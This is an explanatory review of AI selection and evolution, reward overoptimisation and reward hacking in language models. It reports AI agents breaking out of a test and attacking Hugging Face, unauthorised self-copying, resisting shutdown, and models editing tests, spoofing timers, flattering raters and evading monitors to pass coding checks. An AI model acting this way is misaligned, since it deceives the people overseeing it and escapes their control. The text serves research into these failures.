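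The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Hendrycks's three conditions hold for poodles as well as for wolves. The outcome of selection depends on who controls reproduction and which traits they favour. Companies, regulators and customers all select for AI that is obedient and helpful, sometimes to the point of flattery. Boudry and Friederich do accept that selection would start to favour selfish AI systems if such systems escaped and began to reproduce without supervision.

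### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the same question in the journal *PNAS*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They write that selfish replication then "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. In one such system, Tierra, small computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

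An organism doesn't need to be intelligent to do this. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

Everyone in the debate agrees that ecosystem scenarios are dangerous, but they disagree about how close current AI is to one. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the new version to decide whether to keep it. But Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that the tests are standard coding benchmarks that humans chose. The agents are selected for fixing bugs, so this is still breeding, even if it is mostly automated.

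They also disagree about how far the comparison with farm animals holds. Breeders select cows for milk, which doesn't affect whether a farmer can keep them in a field, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what has allowed humans to control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs are no harder to control after decades of selection for greater ability.

Chess programs show that skill doesn't bring a desire for power. But they are a poor test of control, because they deal only with positions on a board and can't do anything to the people running them. A coding agent with internet access could do much more.

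No single breeder controls all AI, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. Some people will select for models that hold users' attention or get past filters, and others for models that can attack computers. Boudry compares them to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who produced today's crops and breeds without any central plan. When a criminal breeds a model for crime, the danger does seem to come from what the criminal wants, though that isn't very reassuring.

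### When control leaks

If selection ever escapes human control, efforts to stop it could make things worse. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a self-copying program has spread widely, and one copy in 10,000 has a change that hides it from security software. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones, and all the survivors multiply at the same rate between sweeps. The odds that a copy is hidden rise a hundredfold with every sweep, so half the copies are hidden after two sweeps and 99% after three. If each sweep deleted only half of the ordinary copies, the hidden ones would need about 13 sweeps to reach half. More effective control therefore selects for evasion faster, unless it catches every copy.

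Ordinary safety testing can have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose developers have 1,000 versions of a model, of which 900 are honest, 90 deceive clumsily and 10 deceive skilfully. Their tests catch 90% of the clumsy deceivers and 10% of the skilful ones, leaving 900 honest versions, nine clumsy deceivers and nine skilful ones. The share of deceptive versions has fallen from 10% to about 2%, which is the kind of improvement Boudry means when he says that companies select against deception. But half of the remaining deceivers are skilful, up from a tenth.

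### The dispute in July 2026

In July 2026, *PNAS* published a short letter from Boudry with a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) defends their claim that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. Developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of a million, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000.

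They also argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say that the behaviour could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. Because the stakes are high, they want regulation before there is proof.

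Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responded later that month. He agrees that developers see only outward behaviour, but points out that the same was true of dog breeders, who knew nothing about genetics for thousands of years. Dog breeders, however, risked less from one bad dog than AI developers do from one bad system. Boudry distrusts general appeals to precaution because they ignore the harm of going without a technology, and gives the opposition to nuclear power as an example. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

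Boudry's main point is that people use the word "goal" for two things. Evolved creatures have lasting drives that go with a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it, while AI systems have narrow targets that depend on context. In biology, a deceiver gains something at another's expense, and its genes spread as a result. A chatbot's future doesn't depend on whether its lies succeed, so Boudry thinks it only appears to deceive, a behaviour it picked up from human text.

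The distinction is useful, but it leaves out the cases that matter most for trained networks. Nobody programmed the CoinRun agent to run past the coin, which counts against Boudry's claim that AI systems don't want anything beyond what people have programmed into them. An agent could also resist shutdown, even without a sense of self, just because it can't finish its task while switched off. Boudry considers this kind of argument weak and speculative. It may be, but it doesn't depend on natural selection, so showing that AI is domesticated doesn't refute it.

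In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay took this for a form of self-preservation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. If METR is right, the incident isn't a sign of a survival drive, though it is alarming for other reasons.

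### From copying to evolving

A program that copies itself evolves only if its copies can differ, so a lineage that came to copy itself perfectly would stop evolving. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation, and so meets one common definition of life. But the models relied on the experiment's environment to run, train and sample from them, much as a virus relies on a cell to reproduce.

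Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to judge how close a real system is. They would check whether:

- it can start new copies of itself without human help;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next;
- something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification;
- some pressure favours certain versions, which could be a benchmark, the market or the need to avoid deletion;
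- it can act on the outside world, for example by renting computers.

They would also require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and to block it from acquiring cloud computing on its own.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but humans chose its benchmarks and none of its agents reproduces outside the experiment. Training an ordinary chatbot is even less like evolution in an ecosystem. Human evolution is therefore poor evidence that training by itself will produce a will to survive, but much better evidence about what would happen to AI systems that copied themselves freely for many generations.

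Boudry expects that even this would lead to a long arms race, like the one against computer viruses, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. He acknowledges that humans are an exception, having driven several species of large animals to extinction, but argues that those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas people would have domesticated AIs on their side. His optimism about runaway AI therefore depends on developers having made those domesticated AIs trustworthy.

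## When and how optimising a proxy lowers true performance

Bulldog breeders kept selecting for flat faces after the trait had started to harm the dogs. Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. The popular version of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong, because many proxies work well enough. Researchers have since studied which proxies can go wrong, how far a policy can optimise one before true performance drops, and whether stopping short of the optimum is any safer.

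### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the two expected returns, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

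Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms. The table compares two proxies that each leave something out. (The last row is an addition to their example.)

| What the robot does | Proxy that counts the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
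| Cleans only the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because a robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1.

The proxy that counts two rooms is safe if the robot always follows a fixed plan. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, so the true reward doesn't fall even if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen. But if the robot can randomise, it can switch from the plan in the last row to the plan in the first row, which raises the proxy from 0.9 to 1 and cuts the true reward from 1.9 to 1.

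Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same return, some small change in these visit counts raises one sum and lowers the other. A policy that takes every action with nonzero probability can be adjusted to produce that change, because its visit counts have room to move in any direction.

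Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy never removes the disagreement between the proxy and true performance, though the disagreement may become very small. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the set of policies within $\varepsilon$ of the proxy's maximum still contains some that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. But if the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

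Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a dishwashing proxy as hackable if a policy that solves climate change would score badly on it, even though missing that policy doesn't matter when training a dishwasher. Nearly every proxy is hackable by this definition, so calling a proxy hackable doesn't help us distinguish good proxies from bad ones. To do that, we need to know how much true reward a policy is likely to lose.

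### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts flawed proxies by what the designer got wrong. The examples below all concern software that controls traffic. Only the first comes from the paper, and the other two illustrate its definitions.

| Flaw | What the designer wants | What the proxy rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Short journeys and gentle acceleration, to reduce emissions | The same two things, with too little weight on acceleration |
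| Wrong concept (ontological) | Short journeys | High average speed |
| Wrong scope | Short journeys on all roads | Short journeys on the motorway |

A proxy that measures the wrong concept can look harmless until a policy exploits it. For example, if 100 cars all travel at 50 miles an hour, their average speed is 50. If the policy holds ten of them at a junction forever and lets the other 90 travel at 60, the average rises to 54 even though ten cars never reach their destinations.

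Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies in four environments, trained agents on each, and scored the agents by the true reward. The true reward fell in only five of the nine cases, so training on a flawed proxy doesn't always measurably lower it.

### Why the true reward often rises first

The simplest explanation for a disappointing result is noise. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a response scoring $x$ above average on the proxy is better than average by only

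$$x \times \frac{\text{variance of the true reward}}{\text{variance of the true reward} + \text{variance of the error}}.$$

If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, a response that scores 4 above average on the proxy is on average only 2 above average in true reward. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but choosing a higher-scoring response still never lowers the true reward on average, so noise of this kind can't explain why the true reward goes down.

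*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of how optimising a proxy can lower true performance. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's visit counts. The achievable points form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. The angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree, from 0°, where they rank all policies identically, to 180°, where they rank them in reverse.

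In a made-up example with only two dimensions, a system has six hours to write a report. Each useful finding takes two hours, and each page of padding takes one. The proxy gives 3 points per finding and 2 per page of padding. The true reward also gives 3 points per finding but deducts 1 per page of padding. The angle between the two rewards is about 52°.

Suppose training starts from a system that does nothing and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

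| Stage | Findings | Pages of padding | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six hours used up | 2.25 | 1.5 | 9.75 | 5.25 |
| Proxy's optimum | 0 | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| Best possible report | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The fractions are averages over many reports. At first the system has time to spare, so it adds both findings and padding, and the true reward rises. Once it has used all six hours, it can add padding only by dropping findings. Dropping a finding loses 3 proxy points but frees enough time for padding worth 4, so from then on every gain in the proxy lowers the true reward.

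Karwowski and colleagues argue that most training methods roughly follow this kind of path. If the angle between the rewards is below 90° and the starting policy lies inside the shape, the true reward must rise until the path hits a face. The path then bends to follow the face, and the true reward may start to fall. This can also happen at each later bend. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely.

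Researchers generated thousands of small environments, including grids, trees and random ones, to measure how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. In each environment, they picked two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and used mixtures of the two as proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder. The effect was milder for agents that gave less weight to later rewards. The 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the experiments didn't use neural networks and real designers don't choose proxies at random.

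### A stopping rule and its price

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer first has to state the largest plausible angle $\theta$ between the proxy and the true reward. Training should then stop at the first step from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert.$$

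Here $\eta_i$ is the list of visit counts for policy $\pi_i$, so the left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved. On the right, $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the length of the vector $R_{\text{proxy}}$, which equals the largest gain per unit of distance that any step could bring.

The rule follows from adding two angles. If a step is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, and the true reward could be up to $\theta$ from the proxy on the other side, the step could be at an angle of up to $\varphi + \theta$ to the true reward. If that sum exceeds 90°, the step might lower the true reward.

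In the report-writing example, the proxy rises by 3.61 per unit of distance at first and by 0.45 once the hours run out. With $\theta = 52°$ the threshold is 2.85, so training stops at that point, with a true reward of 5.25. If the designer wrongly believes that the angle is at most 5°, the threshold is 0.31, so training continues to six pages of padding.

The rule is pessimistic because it allows for every possible true reward within the stated angle. If the designer wants padding as much as the proxy rewards it, stopping at 9.75 loses 2.25 of the 12 available points.

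The rule kept the true reward from falling in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. Most of the experiments had no fall to prevent, so stopping early could never increase the true reward in them. The rule is probably worth using only where a fall would be very harmful. It also requires the visit counts, which designers of large systems can only estimate, and a reliable bound on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge some behaviour directly.

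### The curves of 2022

The best-known measurements come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Measuring true reward with human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of the humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy using each smaller model as a proxy, and scored the result with the gold model.

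They optimised the policy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The gold score first rose and then fell, and these curves fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

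The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that benefit.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, where the KL divergence is 6.25 and the gold score is 1.25 standard deviations above the start. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking the best of 60,000 would lower the gold score only to about 1.16. The gain would disappear at $d = 5$, which would take more than a hundred billion responses.

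By the same calculation, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its height is $\beta d$. Gao and colleagues point out that this curve can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. They fitted the best-of-$n$ curve on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

True performance peaked higher with larger proxies. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, yet their performance peaked at about the same KL divergence as that of smaller ones. This was surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner.

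In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score the policy reached at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same gain, so knowing a safe KL limit for one method doesn't help much in setting one for the other.

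### What later work confirmed and changed

The 2022 curves describe old models, but the general pattern, in which true performance rises and then falls as optimisation continues, also appears in newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods like DPO, which train on human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

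In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain the early rise and account for the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. They prove that if the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point can improve average quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9, so the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is about 3.24 on average.

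Data sets a second limit. A dataset of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ responses, and tells the policy nothing about the rest. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on the gain rises slowly with more data because it depends on a logarithm. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million roughly doubles the logarithm if $p$ is close to 1, which raises the limit by about 41%. The formula also suggests that the KL divergence should grow in line with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units. Optimising less than this leaves information in the data unused, while going further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

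Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. The law levels off where the 2022 curves turn down because it describes the most that any policy could gain from the comparisons, whereas the 2022 curves show the results of optimising particular proxies with particular methods.

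All three studies used a language model to judge true performance. A proxy trained on a language model's judgements may miss the same flaws as that model, and people may object to flaws that neither detects.

### Where limits on optimisation fail

Limiting optimisation can protect people even when the proxy is very bad. Best-of-16 sampling, which keeps the response the proxy scores highest out of 16, makes any kind of response at most 16 times as likely as it was in the original model. If the original model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 responses, the selected responses contain it at most 16 times in 10,000, whatever the proxy rewards.

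A KL penalty is looser because it limits an average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether it works depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. If the errors are light-tailed (huge ones are extremely rare), weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

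Suppose a policy behaves like the original model except that, with a small probability $q$, it picks a response whose reward is too high by at least $x$. Suppose also that the original model picks such a response with probability $1/x^2$ if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, and $e^{-x^2/2}$ if they are light-tailed.

| $q$ | $x$ | Extra proxy reward | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
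|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | about 10 | 0.08 | about 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | about 100 | 0.002 | about 50 million |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets ten times the reward for about a fiftieth of the KL divergence, so no fixed penalty would prevent this. With the light tail, the same strategy requires far too much KL divergence to be worthwhile. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere and that future reward sources may have them.

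A penalty can also measure the wrong kind of change. The usual penalty compares action probabilities, but in a long task, one unusual action can lead to places the original policy rarely reaches. Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of 1,000 steps, and in one trip out of 1,000 its original policy turns onto the motorway at the first junction. A new policy always turns there and otherwise drives as before. The action probabilities differ at only one step, so the KL divergence averages 0.007 per step. Yet the robot now spends nearly all its time in places the original policy almost never visited.

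Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. They use the χ² divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the shares of discounted time that the new and reference policies spend on each state and action. For the robot it is about 999.

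Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy useful if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. In every environment they tested, penalising a policy for visiting different states from the reference policy gave higher true reward than penalising it for having different action probabilities. In some environments, they found it hard to tune the penalty on action probabilities to prevent hacking while still allowing much improvement.

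Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the original guarantee weak against the worst proxies, and prove a related one. Measure the proxy in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and let $r$ be its correlation with the true reward. If the new policy's average proxy reward is $g$, its true reward improves by at least

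$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2},$$

in standard deviations of the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 if $\chi^2$ is 2. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the bound is −0.4, so the policy may have become worse. The guarantee doesn't apply at all if the new policy enters situations that the reference policy never does, since a correlation measured elsewhere can't constrain the reward there. Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst true reward that fits the correlation, and report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments.

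Good performance on a test set does not make a reward model safe to trust, even with either kind of penalty. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a sufficiently low average test error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which a policy trained on the reward model can have high regret. The paper also shows that similar problems persist with the penalties common in RLHF.

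A reward model's average test error is reassuring only when it is small compared with the frequency of the rarest answer in the test data. Suppose a reward model is perfect except on one type of bad answer, which makes up 0.1% of the test data and gets a reward of 1 when its true reward is 0. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy that always gives this answer gets the maximum reward from the model and has a regret of 1. If instead the rarest answer made up one in a million of the data and the average error were one in a hundred million, the error on any single answer could be at most 0.01, and the regret at most 0.02.

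### Is a policy that falls short safer?

Earlier sections showed that trained systems often fall well short of the optimum. A flawed proxy matters less for such systems if exploiting the flaw is harder than doing the task. For example, a weak coding agent may learn to write simple programs long before it could tamper with the test software undetected. But if the exploit is easier than the task, the system's weakness makes the flaw matter more. An agent that can't write the program may still be able to flatter the person marking it, much as Jueng's learner found the 5-point pit but not the more valuable goal.

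In four of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues studied, agents' behaviour changed suddenly and qualitatively as they became more capable. Weaker agents had not been capable enough to find the behaviour that the proxy favoured. If the change is sudden, good results from weaker agents give little warning of it, and a developer who plots true performance against capability could see steady improvement until true performance collapses.

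*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which the policy that maximises a slightly flawed proxy is the worst possible policy under the true reward. An agent earns a large reward for reaching a goal, but it must first pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and after reaching the goal it must wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 20, the wait averages 100 steps, and the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 1 for being in the intermediate state.

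| Policy | Average true reward per step | Average proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Waits forever | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps going to the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

The agent that maximises the proxy stays in the intermediate state forever and never reaches the goal. On the true objective, even an agent that does nothing beats it. The policy the designers want has large regret under the proxy. But an agent has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, so a weak learner might well discover that state first and settle there. In this example, failing to maximise the proxy helps only if the agent happens to overlook the easier source of reward.

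Marklund and colleagues explain how such a flaw can arise when a reward model learns from human choices. People tend to prefer situations with good prospects, but the usual method assumes that they judge only what has already happened. If people compare single steps from the same state, then with enough data the learned reward measures how promising each state is. In the example, this again makes it optimal to stay in the intermediate state.

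Rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal can lead it to keep collecting that reward without reaching the goal. An agent that learned to play Montezuma's Revenge from human preferences climbed a ladder, which was a step towards getting a key, and then stayed at the top indefinitely. Similarly, a hypothetical AI therapist could get credit whenever a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a short time. It could keep collecting that credit by never helping the patient move on to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave. An agent rewarded for progress towards shutting down could also stay on, taking preparatory steps forever.

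*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the other 2026 paper by Marklund and colleagues, makes the strongest argument that limited capability protects against catastrophe. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, and defines an outcome as catastrophic if it is worse than some threshold no higher than what an agent with no knowledge could achieve. Under the paper's conditions, catastrophe results from competence, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal.

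They prove a lower bound on how much information the proxy must carry about the true reward for a perfect optimiser to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(v \,\|\, b\big).$$

Here $v$ is the threshold, $b$ is a small number based on the results of optimising an unrelated reward, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are $v$ and $b$. The probability $p$ is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for. It is tiny because an agent can rarely bring about one exact outcome, so the proxy has to rank a great many alternatives correctly.

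With $v = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons, thousands of times as many as in the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, which is small next to the text that language models learn from, if that text counts as information about what the designers want. For a real coding agent, Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, on the order of terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes.

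The argument's main weakness is its treatment of generalisation. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between them. People generalise much more widely. For example, someone who hates one kind of blackout will probably hate most others. If trained reward models also generalise this widely, the bound could be far too high.

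The same paper proves Goldilocks' law: under a mild condition, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation together beat the uninformed policy, even if the proxy carries very little information. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount, and the gain could be tiny. The law is consistent with the curves of Gao and colleagues, in which some optimisation helps and more does harm. Researchers can use the gold model to find the peak in an experiment, but elsewhere developers need people to check the true performance, which becomes harder to do well as the behaviour becomes more complex.

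Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to systems like today's, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy with frozen parameters. A frozen policy might never search for the best way to raise its proxy. But better software around the model can still raise a system's abilities after its parameters are frozen, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If a system has been safe only because it was too weak to exploit its proxy, an upgrade like that could make it unsafe without any further training.

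## Proxy gaming in large language models

Language models now provide many real cases of specification gaming, which most researchers in this field call cheating or reward hacking. Many come from coding, where models earn their reward in training, and later their benchmark scores, mostly by passing tests.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues sort cases by what the model exploits. It may exploit a surface feature that raters like, such as length or flattery, or a shortcut that reaches the right answer without sound reasoning. It may also exploit a weakness in the judge that scores its work, or part of its environment, such as the test files.

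*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a harmless case. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score replies higher when they mentioned goblins and gremlins. Models trained with it began to mention these creatures more often. OpenAI then used those models' output to train later models, which did the same.

### How often it happens

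METR reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were gaming its tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite one trick from that work, in which a model replaced the function that tells a program the time and so fooled the scorer. METR also tried adding instructions to a task that, judging by the prompts, involved speeding up a program for training neural networks. Rogero reproduces the results:

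| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

These rates are consistent with as few as 20 attempts per instruction, and at that number 70% and 80% differ by only two attempts. So the table shows that none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour, but not that any of them helped.

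Later figures vary widely with the task. According to Rogero, METR found in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a coding test. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. A working programmer might do the same, but it makes the test a poor measure of ability. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. It found many of both, but classed only about 2% of the sessions as severe.

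### Tests that no honest program can pass

Most of these rates depend on somebody noticing the cheating. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making tasks that nobody could pass honestly. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong value, and in the "conflicting" version, a new test contradicts an existing one. They instructed the model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

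One set comes from SWE-bench, where models must fix real bugs in large software projects, and has 349 tasks in each version. The other comes from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained problems, and has 103 tasks in each version. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory answers. Other programs counted the calls from a test and changed their answer on the second, or detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

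Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% under the strict one. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the model end a task by flagging it for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Perhaps "do not cheat" had so little effect in METR's experiment because it gave the model nothing else to do when it got stuck.

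Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them and preserved ordinary performance, though other ways of cheating still worked.

Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. They suggest that a model may need to understand the code even to find a shortcut. This supports the earlier point that a weak policy is safer only when the exploit is harder to find than the honest solution.

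The rates are weak evidence about normal use, where most tasks have an honest solution. Claude models monitoring the same transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had followed a faulty test and justified this as "backward compatibility".

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

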